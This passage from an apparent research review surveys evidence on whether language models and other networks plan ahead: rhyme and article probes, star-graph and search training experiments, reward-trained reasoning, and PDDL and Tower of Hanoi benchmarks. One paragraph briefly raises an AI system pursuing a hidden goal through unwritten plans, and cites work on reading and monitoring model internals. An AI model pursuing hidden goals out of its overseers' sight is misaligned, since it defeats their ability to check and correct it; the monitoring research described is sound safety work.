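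Steering at the last word of the first line is also ambiguous evidence of planning, because it may do little more than make the model act as if it had read "pain" instead of "sick". That would change the rhyme whether or not the model planned. *What's the plan?* provides stronger evidence with the test that removes the first line, because that test relies on the words leading up to the rhyme.

Hanna and Ameisen's version of that test is harder to pass. They left the first line in place, so the model could still attend to it, and they tested whether an altered line led to the new rhyme better than the original line did. Maar and colleagues tested only whether a line led to its own rhyme more often than chance. A model that plans backward only slightly could therefore pass their test but fail Hanna and Ameisen's. Hanna and Ameisen's procedure also missed many rhyme features, so their intervention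 may have left part of the original plan in place.

The results on articles are more consistent. Maar and colleagues found that steering toward a different answer shifted the balance between "a" and "an" in all 23 models. But a model can shift in the right direction without reliably choosing "an", and the researchers had selected questions that small models could answer. Their finding is therefore compatible with the undeveloped planning features in the mid-sized Qwen models.

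Some of the disagreement reflects real differences between models. Llama-3 70B is more than twice the size of Gemma-3 27B but makes almost no use of the line break, so size alone can't explain where a model stores its plan. Nobody has identified what in Gemma's design or training explains the difference. Within a model family, though, Maar et al. and Hanna and Ameisen both found that planning tends to increase with size.

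### How many words ahead

In these experiments, models look ahead by one word to choose between "a" and "an", and by about eight tokens for a rhyme. Both tasks nearly determine what comes later, which makes them convenient to study but possibly unrepresentative. *Where's the Plan?* therefore also tested probes on ordinary text. The probes were less accurate for words further ahead, and at eight tokens they did no better than guessing from word frequency, even in large models.

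The models in this test always wrote their most probable next token, so the text so far determined the later words. The probes still couldn't recover those words from the activations. This suggests that the models hadn't represented exact words that far ahead, although they may have represented a topic or a rough sentence structure, which a probe for exact words would miss.

Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, avoided probes. They compressed blocks of activations into a small set of codes and measured how much the code $A$ from before the model starts writing has in common with the code $B$ from a later point:

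$$I(A;B) = \sum_{a,b} p(a,b)\,\log_2\frac{p(a,b)}{p(a)\,p(b)}$$

Here $p(a,b)$ is how often codes $a$ and $b$ occur together, while $p(a)$ and $p(b)$ are how often each occurs overall. If each point has two equally common codes and the earlier code always determines the later one, the result is 1 bit. If the codes are unrelated, the result is zero.

The researchers applied this to artificial grammars, path-finding problems and natural language, and found that the horizon depends on the task. Early activations contained information about tokens well beyond the next one when a task required foresight, but mostly about the next token when only local grammar mattered. Training a model to predict several tokens at once extended its horizon only modestly.

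The models also retained information about correct continuations that they didn't go on to write. This matters for the three-part definition of planning, which requires a system to form alternatives. But the method measures only association, so it can't show that the models compared these alternatives or used them to choose what to write.

### Larger and newer models

Most of this research is on models far smaller than the leading ones, because outsiders need access to the weights and the tools are expensive to run on large networks. The evidence on larger models comes mainly from their developers.

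Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a way to translate a model's activations into ordinary sentences. One copy of the model writes a description of an activation, and another copy tries to reconstruct the activation from the description alone. Training rewards both copies for an accurate reconstruction. For Claude Opus 4.6, a much more capable model than Claude 3.5 Haiku, the method produced a description of the model already planning to end a couplet with "rabbit".

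The descriptions can be wrong and sometimes mention details that aren't in the text, so Anthropic looks for recurring themes and tries to confirm them by other methods. *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, a blog post about the technique, reports that researchers also changed the model's output by editing some descriptions. This is causal evidence for those examples and makes it likely that newer models still plan rhymes, but it doesn't measure how often or how far ahead they plan.

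### From a rhyme to a course of action

Planning a rhyme is unusually easy because the model writes every word between the plan and the goal, so nothing else can interfere. The model has to find phrases that lead naturally to a rhyme such as "rabbit", but it doesn't have to predict how customers, software or a competitor would respond to its actions.

It is also unclear whether the model compares its options. Claude had features for both "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break, but nobody has shown that it works out the line each would lead to and picks the better one. One word may start out with more support than the other.

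Training on existing text may do little to make models plan further ahead. If a model wrongly predicts "a" before "accountant", the text still supplies the correct "an" for the next prediction. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that models may face more pressure to plan when training makes them continue from their own words, mistakes included, as some kinds of reinforcement learning do.

These experiments concern only plans that a model doesn't write down. Hanna and Ameisen study such plans because an AI system that pursued a hidden goal might need them. They saw little complex planning in models of up to 14 billion parameters but recommend monitoring it as models grow.

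## Training experiments in which planning appeared or failed to appear

Examining a finished network can show that it plans, but not which part of its training caused it to plan. To find that out, researchers train networks in different ways and compare what they learn.

### A habit test for a network trained by reward

An early positive result came from neuroscience. *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system* (Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2018) tested a recurrent network on the "two-step task", a choice game that psychologists use to distinguish planning from habit in people and rats.

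In each round, the player chooses left or right and ends up in one of two rooms. In the version described in *Learning to reinforcement learn* (Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2016), left leads to room A 75% of the time and to room B otherwise, while right does the reverse. One room gives a reward 90% of the time and the other 10%. The good room can change from one game to the next, so the player has to discover which it is. If it is A, going left is rewarded in 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 70% of rounds, and going right in 30%.

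Rounds with an unlikely result help distinguish habit from planning. Suppose the player goes right, which usually leads to room B, but lands in room A and gets a reward. A player driven by habit goes right again because going right was followed by a reward. A player who plans goes left because that is the better way to reach room A, where the reward was. If room A had given no reward, the player driven by habit would switch to left, while the planner would go right again to reach room B.

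Wang and colleagues trained the network model-free on many games, giving it its previous action and reward as inputs at each step. They then froze its weights, so it could adapt to a new game only through changes in its internal activity. Its choices followed the planner's pattern. In the 2016 version, it did no better than chance when the researchers withheld the reward information.

This pattern doesn't prove that the network planned, and Wang and colleagues warned in 2016 that other explanations were possible. The chances of reaching each room never changed between games, so the network could have learned a rule that requires no prediction, such as "go left after a reward in room A or no reward in room B, and otherwise go right". The 2018 study ruled out one such alternative by checking how rewards from several rounds earlier influenced each choice. It also found that the network's reward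 expectations closely matched those of an algorithm that uses a world model. Both results show that the network had learned the game's structure, but they are weaker evidence of planning than the interventions on the Sokoban networks.

Another game in the 2016 paper shows how a habit can look like foresight. The player has eleven levers and five pulls. One of the first ten levers gives a reward of 5, and the other nine give 1. The eleventh gives at most 1, but the amount reveals which lever gives 5. The trained network pulled the eleventh lever first, accepting an expected reward of 0.55 instead of the 1.4 expected from a random pull among the first ten, and then collected 5 on each remaining pull. Because the eleventh lever was the informative one in every game, the network only needed a habit, learned in training, of pulling it first.

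A later extension comes closer to planning at the time of action. *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* (2023) describes a network that updates its policy from imagined experience generated by a learned world model.

### The first step on a star-shaped graph

Models trained to predict text failed on a puzzle that looks much easier than Sokoban. *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) used star-shaped graphs, in which several arms lead outward from a central point. The model receives the graph's connections in shuffled order, along with the centre and a goal at the end of one arm, and has to write the path from the centre to the goal.

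Here is a small example with centre 4 and goal 3:

8→3, 4→5, 2→6, 4→1, 7→0, 9→2, 4→9, 1→8, 5→7

The answer is 4, 1, 8, 3. Someone solving this by hand would probably work backward from 3 to 8, then to 1, then to 4. The only decision is at the first step, where 4 leads to 1, 5 or 9.

Ordinary training mixes this decision with easier predictions. When the model predicts each number, it sees the correct answer up to that point. After "4, 1", it can find the connection that starts with 1 and copy the 8. After "4, 1, 8", it can copy the 3 in the same way. Neither prediction requires looking at the goal. The model soon learns this shortcut, and the later numbers then don't help it learn how to choose an arm. After training, it picks an arm at random and follows it perfectly, often to the wrong end, as in 4, 5, 7, 0.

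Bachmann and Nagarajan confirmed this by giving trained models a first step onto a random arm. On all but the 20-arm graphs, the models almost always followed that arm to its end, whatever the goal was.

They also tried two changes to the training. One replaced the correct answer so far with meaningless placeholders, so the model had to predict the whole path from the list of connections. The other had the model write the path backward from the goal, which removes the difficult choice. The table gives the share of new graphs solved by GPT-2 Large, an OpenAI language model from 2019, after training on 200,000 examples. Arm lengths include the centre.

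| Graph | Random guess | Ordinary training | Answer so far hidden | Path written backward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 arms of 5 points | 50% | 48.9% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| 2 arms of 20 points | 50% | 49.2% | 0% | 99.9% |
| 5 arms of 5 points | 20% | 19.4% | 99.0% | 99.6% |
| 10 arms of 5 points | 10% | 10.3% | 97.8% | 99.8% |
| 20 arms of 5 points | 5% | 3.5% | 0% | 99.9% |

The zeros are cases where hiding the answer made the task too hard to learn. Smaller models trained from scratch rarely learned the task with the answer hidden, even on the easier graphs.

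The first step is hard to learn even without the shortcut. When the researchers trained GPT-2 Large to predict only that step, it did no better than chance. They argue that it failed because the model gets no credit for a partly correct method. If finding the first step takes four operations in sequence, and the model could use any of ten operations at each stage, there are 10⁴ = 10,000 possible methods. Getting three of the four operations right is no better than getting none right, so training can't improve the method gradually.

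Bachmann and Nagarajan suspected that the same problem affects richer tasks. A novelist may decide how a plot resolves before writing the conflict, but a model that has already seen the conflict can learn to predict the resolution without learning to plan it. They did not test this, and they acknowledged that their results might not extend to very large models or ordinary text.

### Easier problems along the way

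Small changes to the puzzle make it learnable. In *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, Frydenlund (2025) confirmed that small models fail under the original arrangement, even on graphs with only nine points. They succeeded when the goal could be any point along an arm during training. In the example above, goal 1 requires no working backward, goal 8 requires one step and goal 3 requires two, so the model can learn the easy cases first and build on them. Mixing arms of different lengths also worked, as did hiding parts of the correct answer.

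These models still learned by predicting the next token, so the original failure doesn't show that next-token training can't teach look-ahead. Frydenlund also doubts that the puzzle is hard because the model must choose an arm. In one test, the model first had to write down which starting point went with which end point for every arm. This required following each arm but not choosing among them, yet the model learned the task in only 4 of 80 training runs. The main difficulty seems to be following a chain of connections internally, which a planner must do to predict where an option leads.

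None of Frydenlund's changes kept working as the arms became longer or more numerous. Other researchers have changed what the model predicts. *The Belief State Transformer* (2024) adds a second component that reads backward from the end of the text, and the resulting model solves star graphs that an ordinary transformer fails to solve. *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* (2025) compared several training objectives on a graph with five arms of length five. Only the model that also learned which tokens would come sooner solved every test case. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) trained a model to predict its own next internal state as well as the next token. That model solved close to 100% of the star graphs of every shape tested.

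A model can also succeed by learning one graph thoroughly. In *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2025) had each model memorise the connections of one large star-shaped graph, instead of reading a new graph each time. They then trained the models to name the first step toward three-quarters of the end points. The models were up to 100% accurate on the remaining end points, even in graphs with as many as 50,000 points.

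The explanation is that the models gave points on the same arm similar internal representations, although training had shown them only the individual connections. To find the first step, a model could pick the neighbour of the centre whose representation was most similar to the goal's, without tracing the arm. This is closer to amortisation than to planning. In the same way, an experienced worker may know which department handles a complaint without thinking through who will pass it on. That knowledge would be of little use at a new company, and having memorised one star likewise helps little on a new graph.

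### Search on larger graphs

Star graphs require only one choice. In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, Saparov, Pawar and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers to name the next point on a route to the goal in more varied graphs. They generated new examples throughout training, so the models never ran out of data.

How well the models searched depended heavily on the graphs they were trained on. In randomly generated graphs, a model can usually find the right turn by looking only one or two steps ahead, and models trained on these graphs did badly when they had to look further. The researchers then built a balanced set of graphs, in which short and long searches were equally common and simple shortcuts didn't help. A six-layer model trained on this set was almost perfect on random, star-shaped and balanced test graphs. When the training examples required at most 12 steps of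 look-ahead, the model could also manage 13 and 14, but no more.

Saparov and colleagues found that the successful models work on the whole graph at once. For each point, the model records which other points can be reached from it. If one layer has recorded that 1 leads to 3 and that 3 leads to 5, the next layer can record that 1 leads to 5. The distance covered can double with each layer, as in the pairing method that lets a transformer follow many swaps of cups in a few rounds. The model plans, because it predicts where the available moves lead and uses the result to choose one, although it doesn't try routes one at a time.

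But this method became harder to learn as the graphs grew. For a model of fixed size, the share of training runs that succeeded fell almost to zero. Larger models made faster progress at first, but they were no more reliable at getting from a partial solution to a complete one. When models were allowed to write out their search, they could learn the written version with only three or four layers, but they still struggled with larger graphs.

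Saparov and colleagues concluded that making transformers bigger would not give them robust search abilities under standard training. This conclusion extrapolates far beyond the small models they tested, and they acknowledged that much larger models, or training that moves gradually from easy to hard problems, might do better.

Later work supports matching the training problems to the model. In *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025) proved that a simplified transformer with $L$ layers can determine exactly whether two points in a graph are connected if no two connected points are more than $3^L$ steps apart (27 steps for three layers). When most training graphs were within that limit, the model learned the exact method. Training on graphs beyond the limit led it to learn a rule of thumb based on how many connections each point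 has. Removing the graphs that were too hard led standard transformers to learn the exact method as well. Harder training examples can therefore make a model less likely to learn to search.

*Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (Ma and Sojoudi, 2026) proves that a two-layer transformer can learn to write out a depth-first search from suitably chosen examples and apply it to new graphs. Depth-first search follows one branch until it fails, then returns to the last point with an untried option. The paper also proves that a transformer with $k$ layers, for $k$ of at least 3, can look $1 + 2^{k-3}$ steps ahead before each written move, which is 2 steps with three layers and 129 with ten. This second result concerns what such a network could compute, and doesn't guarantee that training would produce that ability.

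### Reward for the right answer

The graph experiments mostly gave models correct solutions to imitate. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported a different approach in *DeepSeek-R1*. The company took a large language model trained to predict text and gave it mathematics, programming and logic problems whose answers a program could check.

DeepSeek trained a version called R1-Zero by rewarding it for correct final answers and for putting its reasoning between two markers. DeepSeek did not reward any particular way of reasoning, score the intermediate steps or first train the model on worked examples. During training, R1-Zero's accuracy on a single attempt at the AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%.

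The model also wrote much longer reasoning. It increasingly went back over earlier steps and tried other approaches, and in one example DeepSeek highlighted, it interrupted its own algebra to start again. This backtracking resembles a search through possible solutions. DeepSeek presented it as emerging from the reward, because nobody had told the model to do it.

The final R1 model is less useful as evidence on this question. R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed languages, so DeepSeek began R1's training with thousands of examples of long, readable reasoning. Any backtracking in R1 could have come partly from those examples.

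### Four habits in a number game

R1-Zero's training did not show whether a different starting model would have learned the same habits. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi and colleagues (2025) investigated this with Countdown, a game in which players use arithmetic to combine given numbers into a target number. They looked for four behaviours in the models' written reasoning.

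Suppose the numbers are 3, 4, 7 and 25 and the target is 96. A player might try 25 × 3 = 75, see that 4 and 7 can't make up the difference, and abandon that approach (backtracking). The player might decide to make 100 first and then adjust it (subgoal setting). The player could also work backward from the target, noting that 96 is 3 more than 93 and 93 is 7 less than 100 (backward chaining). The player can then check that 25 × 4 − 7 + 3 equals 96 (verification).

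Subgoal setting and backward chaining most clearly resemble planning, since both organise the work before the player does it. Backtracking and verification together form a simple search, in which the player proposes a solution, works out its result and rejects it if it misses the target.

Researchers gave the same reward training to two models with about 3 billion parameters each, Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 and Meta's Llama-3.2. Both started with low scores, but Qwen reached about 60% accuracy and Llama only about 30%. Before the training, Qwen already backtracked and checked its answers some of the time, while Llama seldom did.

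To test whether this explained the gap, the researchers first trained Llama briefly on solutions that displayed the behaviours, a step they called priming. Llama then improved about as much as Qwen under the same reward training. Priming worked nearly as well when the solutions reached wrong answers, but padding of the same length without any reasoning did not help. Llama therefore seems to have benefited from the behaviours rather than from correct answers or extra space to write. In a further test, Llama also caught up after extra training on mathematical text that the researchers had selected and rewritten to contain more of these behaviours.

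After the researchers primed Llama with all four habits, reward training led it to use backtracking and verification more, and subgoal setting and backward chaining less. This makes sense in Countdown, where a wrong attempt wastes only a few lines of text. The result may be a poor guide to work in which each attempt costs money or can't be undone.

Counting such behaviours can show that a text contains a change of approach, but not that the change affected the answer. *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (2026), for example, used a language model to count instances of backtracking, verification and subgoal setting in reasoning text. The priming experiment is stronger evidence because it altered these behaviours and measured the change in accuracy.

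### Whether reward creates planning or amplifies it

One view is that reward training mostly amplifies habits that models have already picked up from human text, which is full of people correcting themselves and working toward subgoals. Gandhi and colleagues' results fit this view, as does the finding in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) that the model DeepSeek started from produced self-correcting passages before any reward training.

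Another general reason to expect amplification is that reward can reinforce only what a model sometimes does. Bachmann and Nagarajan doubted that feedback alone could teach planning to a model that gives the right plan almost no probability, because the model would hardly ever have a success to learn from.

A team at Tsinghua University tested the idea by allowing models many attempts at each problem, in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue and colleagues, 2025). If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ on each attempt, the chance that at least one of $k$ independent attempts succeeds is

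$$1-(1-p)^k$$

The reward-trained models did better than the original models with one attempt, but with enough attempts the original models solved as many problems or more. A model that succeeds only 1% of the time still has a 92% chance of at least one success in 256 attempts. On this evidence, reward training made good solutions more frequent without extending the range of problems the models could solve.

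Others reply that the training was too short or too narrow. In *ProRL* (2025), researchers at NVIDIA continued reward training for much longer and on a wider range of tasks. The resulting model solved some problems that the original model failed no matter how many attempts it was given.

Outside language models, reward can produce planning without human examples. The Sokoban networks learned to extend and compare routes from reward alone. *Agentic Transformers Provably Learn to Search via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves a related result for an idealised transformer exploring a hidden tree. Training starts with trees one level deep. After this stage, the agent still tends to get stuck lower down in larger trees because it hasn't learned to move back up when it runs out of options there. Further training on trees two levels deep teaches it to do this, and it can then search deeper trees.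 Reward teaches the agent to backtrack only because the first problems are easy enough to solve without backtracking.

Much of the disagreement is about what counts as new. A model that backtracks once in a hundred attempts already has the habit in some sense, but nobody could rely on it to do a job. Making that habit dependable may be worth more to an employer than adding a new one. If longer training lets a model combine several weak habits to solve problems it never solved before, it becomes hard to distinguish amplifying existing abilities from creating new ones. The evidence favours amplification as the main explanation for the early gains of small language models, but it doesn't establish a limit on what longer training can produce.

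### When planning appeared

Planning appeared most reliably when training left no easier way to succeed. The same type of network learned to search when trained on balanced graphs but not when trained on random ones, because looking one or two steps ahead was usually enough to solve the random graphs. Varied problems also help, because a model can memorise one giant star-shaped graph but not a new graph every time.

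The model also needed problems it could already solve some of the time. Goals partway along an arm, graphs within the network's capacity and shallow trees all gave training early successes to build on. Human text seems to have done the same for language models by supplying habits that reward could strengthen. The model needed enough computation too, as layers or written steps, but more computation did not make up for unsuitable examples.

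For this reason, records of finished work may be poor training data for planning. In a project file, each step usually follows naturally from the one before, like the later points on a star's arm, but the file contains little about why the team chose that project over the alternatives. A model could learn to continue such files very well without learning to choose a project. Developers who want it to learn that choice may have to reward it for how projects turn out, starting with projects small enough that it sometimes succeeds.

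## Tests of plans that can be checked

Researchers can also ask a model to write out a plan and have a program check whether the plan works. This method doesn't require access to the model's internal activity, so researchers can use it on large commercial models whose weights outsiders can't examine. It also lets models reason in writing before they answer.

### How a program checks a plan

A classical planning problem has a starting state, a goal and a set of actions. Each action has preconditions, which must be true before the action is possible, and effects, which are the changes it makes. Nothing is hidden and nothing happens by chance. Planning researchers usually write these problems in a standard language called PDDL, which conventional planning programs can read.

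*PlanBench* (Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues, 2022) used Blocksworld, a standard puzzle in which a hand rearranges blocks on a table using four actions.

| Action | Preconditions | Effects |
|---|---|---|
| Pick up X | X is on the table with nothing on it, and the hand is empty | The hand holds X |
| Put down X | The hand holds X | X is on the table, and the hand is empty |
| Unstack X from Y | X is on Y with nothing on it, and the hand is empty | The hand holds X, and nothing is on Y |
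| Stack X on Y | The hand holds X, and nothing is on Y | X is on Y, and the hand is empty |

Suppose a yellow block sits on a red one, and a blue block stands alone. The goal is a tower with yellow at the bottom, blue in the middle and red on top. Taking the yellow block off and stacking red on blue achieves half of the goal, but it's a mistake, because the hand can't pick up the blue block while the red one is on it. This plan works:

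1. Unstack yellow from red.
2. Put down yellow.
3. Pick up blue.
4. Stack blue on yellow.
5. Pick up red.
6. Stack red on blue.

A program called a validator checks the plan one action at a time, starting from the initial state. For each action, it confirms that the preconditions hold and then applies the effects. At the end, it compares the final state with the goal. If a model left out step 2, the hand would still be holding the yellow block at "pick up blue", and the validator would reject the plan there.

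A valid plan doesn't have to be the shortest. In one *PlanBench* example, GPT-4 took a block off its tower unnecessarily and used six actions where four would do, but the plan still passed.

### Familiar problems with unfamiliar names

Blocksworld is decades old and appears in a lot of text, so a model might solve it by adapting plans it has seen. *PlanBench* therefore includes disguised versions, called Mystery Blocksworld, that replace the names of actions and conditions with misleading words or random strings. A disguised rule might be "you can only zorp an object if it is murky". The rules still fit together in the same way, so the change makes no difference to a conventional planner. Subbarao Kambhampati, who helped create *PlanBench*, is a prominent critic of claims that language models can plan.

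Disguising the problems made a large difference to language models. *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023) reports that GPT-3 solved none of 600 problems disguised with misleading words, and that a version trained to follow instructions solved seven. Later models did better on the plain problems. By 2024 the best of them, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, solved 62.5%, according to the researchers, quoted by the technology news site The Decoder. Scores on the disguised problems stayed close to zero. *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024) attributes this pattern to "approximate retrieval", meaning that the models recalled something similar and adjusted it.

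That was a reasonable conclusion about those models, though a lower score alone doesn't prove that a model was only remembering. People also find a puzzle harder when its rules are nonsense. A drop to almost zero is stronger evidence, because these problems have at most five blocks and need at most 16 actions.

The first models trained to reason in writing did much better. In *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024), OpenAI's o1-preview solved 97.8% of the plain problems, 52.8% of those with misleading words and 37.3% of those with random strings. In a second domain, moving packages, it solved 94% of the plain problems and 52% of the disguised ones. The researchers added that these gains weren't robust on longer problems or problems with no solution.

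Some models still do worse when the names in a planning problem are changed. Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026), in *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, gradually replaced the names in Blocksworld, and the success rate of the model they tested fell from 67.5% with the original names to 40% with all of them replaced.

### Frontier models against conventional planners

In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) ran a much harder comparison, which they have since extended to newer models. They took eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition and generated 45 new problems in each, 360 in all. Besides Blocksworld and Sokoban, the domains include running a lift, delivering packages, coordinating planetary rovers and making sandwiches for children with allergies. Some of the Blocksworld problems have hundreds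 of blocks.

The language models had one attempt at each problem and no tools. The test compared them with LAMA, a planner that researchers often use as a baseline, and with DecStar and Scorpion Maidu, two winners from the 2023 competition. Each planner had 30 minutes per problem. The table gives the number of problems solved.

| System | Plain names | Disguised names |
|---|---|---|
| LAMA | 204 | 204 |
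| DecStar | 227 | 227 |
| Scorpion Maidu | 234 | 234 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |

GPT-5 matched LAMA on the plain problems, and Gemini 3.1 Pro beat all three planners. With disguised names, it solved only 14 fewer problems and almost equalled the best planner. The old claim that language models can't plan in this sense is out of date. Developers have since released stronger models, so these scores are best read as a minimum.

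Gemini's written reasoning shows that it regularly recognised four of the disguised domains, including Blocksworld and Sokoban, from the structure of their rules. Recognising a domain doesn't seem to have helped it keep its score, though. Gemini 3.1 Pro went from 104 solved problems to 97 in those four domains, and from 141 to 134 in the four it never recognised. The equal loss of seven problems in each group doesn't fit well with the explanation that it was recalling solutions.

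The results differ widely between domains, which the totals don't show. Gemini 3.1 Pro beat Scorpion Maidu by 44 to 23 at making sandwiches, but lost by 16 to 31 at coordinating rovers and by 15 to 22 at Sokoban. Corrêa and colleagues observe that language models do especially well where the same pattern of actions repeats. The planners also need far less computing power. They typically solve a problem within seconds on one processor core, whereas the language models need clusters of specialised chips.

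### Longer plans

Some of these plans are very long. GPT-5 produced a valid plan of 1,729 steps for the lift. In *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026), Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied how far this ability extends and whether the plans are as short as possible. They tested the company's Gemini 3 Pro on Blocksworld problems in which the model has to dig particular blocks out of different towers and stack them.

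The shortest plan for such a problem has a simple formula. If $T$ is the set of blocks to be stacked and $d(b)$ is the number of blocks on top of block $b$, the length is

$$\sum_{b \in T} 2\,d(b) + 2(|T|-1)$$

In one problem with 50 blocks, the goal was to put block 3 on block 16. Block 3 had seven blocks on top of it and block 16 had three. Moving those ten to the table takes 20 actions, and moving block 3 takes two more, for a total of 22.

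Gemini 3 Pro found the shortest possible plans for problems with more than 100 such blocks, while LAMA had difficulty at about 25. Gemini could also solve large problems when the researchers rewrote the blocks as an abstract network of nodes, though it became unreliable sooner. In the set that varied the number of blocks to be stacked, it solved about 58% of the problems and found the shortest plan for only 21%, which conflicts with Bohnet and colleagues' description of its successful plans as consistently optimal.

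The length of Gemini's reasoning suggests that it worked through a known method, such as "find the tower, clear it, move the block". It wrote about 47 tokens for each step of the shortest plan, however long the plan was, whereas comparing many alternatives would normally take more text per step as the problem grew. In most of these problems each tower can be cleared separately, so there is little to compare, but LAMA has to discover this by searching. When the researchers put two of the required blocks in each tower, Gemini solved about as many problems, but its plans were typically 25–35% longer than necessary.

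Other results from 2026 are much worse. *Language Models as Higher-Order Planning Formalizers* (Jiang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash solved at most 20% of Blocksworld problems with 30 blocks. These are lighter models than Gemini 3 Pro, and the problems were in English rather than PDDL, so the two findings don't contradict each other. Together they show that one model's good score on one version of a puzzle is a poor predictor of scores for other models or versions.

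The same study also tested having the model only translate the problem into PDDL, for a conventional planner to solve. Gemini 3 Flash translated problems with up to 100 blocks perfectly. The researchers checked the translations directly, because the planner ran out of time on the largest problems. This result may matter more to an employer than whether the model can plan alone, because if the model can describe a job accurately, a conventional planner can search for the plan.

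A long plan isn't always a hard one, either. In *SokoBench*, Monti, Nicolini and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5 and two other models on Sokoban levels that consist of a straight corridor with one box. The player only has to keep pushing the box, yet the models became unreliable beyond about 25 moves. The preprint attributes this to a limit on forward planning, while the published version attributes it to accumulating errors and difficulty with counting. The second explanation is more convincing because a corridor offers no alternatives to compare.

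### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

The same confusion between long plans and hard ones appears in a dispute that began in June 2025. In the Apple paper *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) used four puzzles, which they could make steadily harder, to test models trained to reason in writing. One puzzle was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one.

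Moving $n$ disks means moving the top $n-1$ out of the way, moving the largest, and then moving the $n-1$ back on top. Each extra disk therefore doubles the minimum number of moves and adds one, so $n$ disks take at least $2^n-1$ moves. That is 31 for five disks, 255 for eight and 1,023 for ten.

The models, which included Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, did well with few disks and failed almost completely with about eight or nine or more. Near that point they began to write less reasoning, although they had room for more. Giving them the algorithm in the prompt didn't help. Some critics of language models took the paper as confirmation of what they had long argued, and Communications of the ACM ran a commentary called *A Knockout Blow for LLMs*.

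One of the two main objections in Lawsen (2025), *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply written largely by Claude Opus, was that some answers were too long for the models to write out. At roughly ten tokens per move, a model limited to 64,000 tokens has room for the 4,095 moves of a 12-disk puzzle but not for the 8,191 moves of a 13-disk one. In a small number of trials, Lawsen instead asked several models for a short program that prints the moves, and they handled 15 disks with very high accuracy.

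The other objection was that some of the puzzles had no solution. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents cross a river in a boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is also there. The puzzle is impossible with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, but Apple had counted the models' failures on those versions.

The second objection was correct, and Apple's revised paper considers only puzzles with fewer than six pairs. The first objection, that the models ran out of space, explains less than it seems to. Lawsen accepts that the models failed well before that point, and suggests that they chose to stop early. Apple replies that the models' first mistake usually came near the beginning, at around move 40 of 255 with eight disks. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) tested the objection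 by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time. The model still began to fail at about eight disks.

The failures were real, but the models probably lacked reliability rather than the ability to plan. The Tower of Hanoi has a known method that determines every move, and the models failed even when they were given it. A model that gets 99.9% of moves right has a 77% chance of completing eight disks without an error, a 36% chance with ten, and practically none with twenty, which takes over a million moves. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system built from language models that completed a puzzle of that length without a mistake.

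River Crossing is a better test of planning because it is short and offers real choices. Claude 3.7 Sonnet usually went wrong after about four moves, even with three pairs, which need only 11 moves. But Gemini 2.5 Pro had little trouble with three pairs, and Dellibarda Varela and colleagues found that it could also solve the puzzle with 100 pairs and a boat for four. A simple routine works there: two pairs cross, one pair brings the boat back, and this repeats until everyone is over. Gemini struggled most with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where no such routine works.

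### What a valid plan leaves open

These tests measure whether a model can produce a valid plan when someone asks for one and supplies the rules. They don't show how the model found the plan. In Blocksworld, Gemini 3.1 Pro often moved every block to the table and then built the towers from scratch. On the three-block problem above, that routine produces exactly the six actions listed, without comparing alternatives. Chapman's block-stacking program, Blockhead, worked similarly. A model can therefore do little searching and still outscore a planner that searches, though this is less plausible for Sokoban, where no simple routine is reliable.

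Kokel et al. (2026), in *ACPBench Hard*, test separate planning skills by asking models which actions are possible in a given state, what an action would change and whether a goal can still be reached. Most of the models tested scored below 65%. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, gave the same questions to open models with up to 27 billion parameters. Larger models that reasoned in writing were better at predicting the effects of single actions, but hardly any better at judging what was reachable. In the statistical model that fitted best, the chances of success on the two skills multiply, so strength in one doesn't make up for weakness in the other. A language model with a 90% chance on the first skill and 20% on the second would correctly answer only 18% of questions that need both.

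In the same study, probes of the models' activations classified proposed answers as valid or invalid with 66% accuracy, compared with only 50% for the models' own written judgements. A written answer can thus understate what a model has worked out. Researchers also can't use it to determine whether the model compared plans internally, and need interventions like those on the Sokoban networks to do so.

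The tests also don't show whether a model would plan without being asked. Their prompts request a plan and often include a worked example, but a person who gives an agent a job may describe only the result they want.

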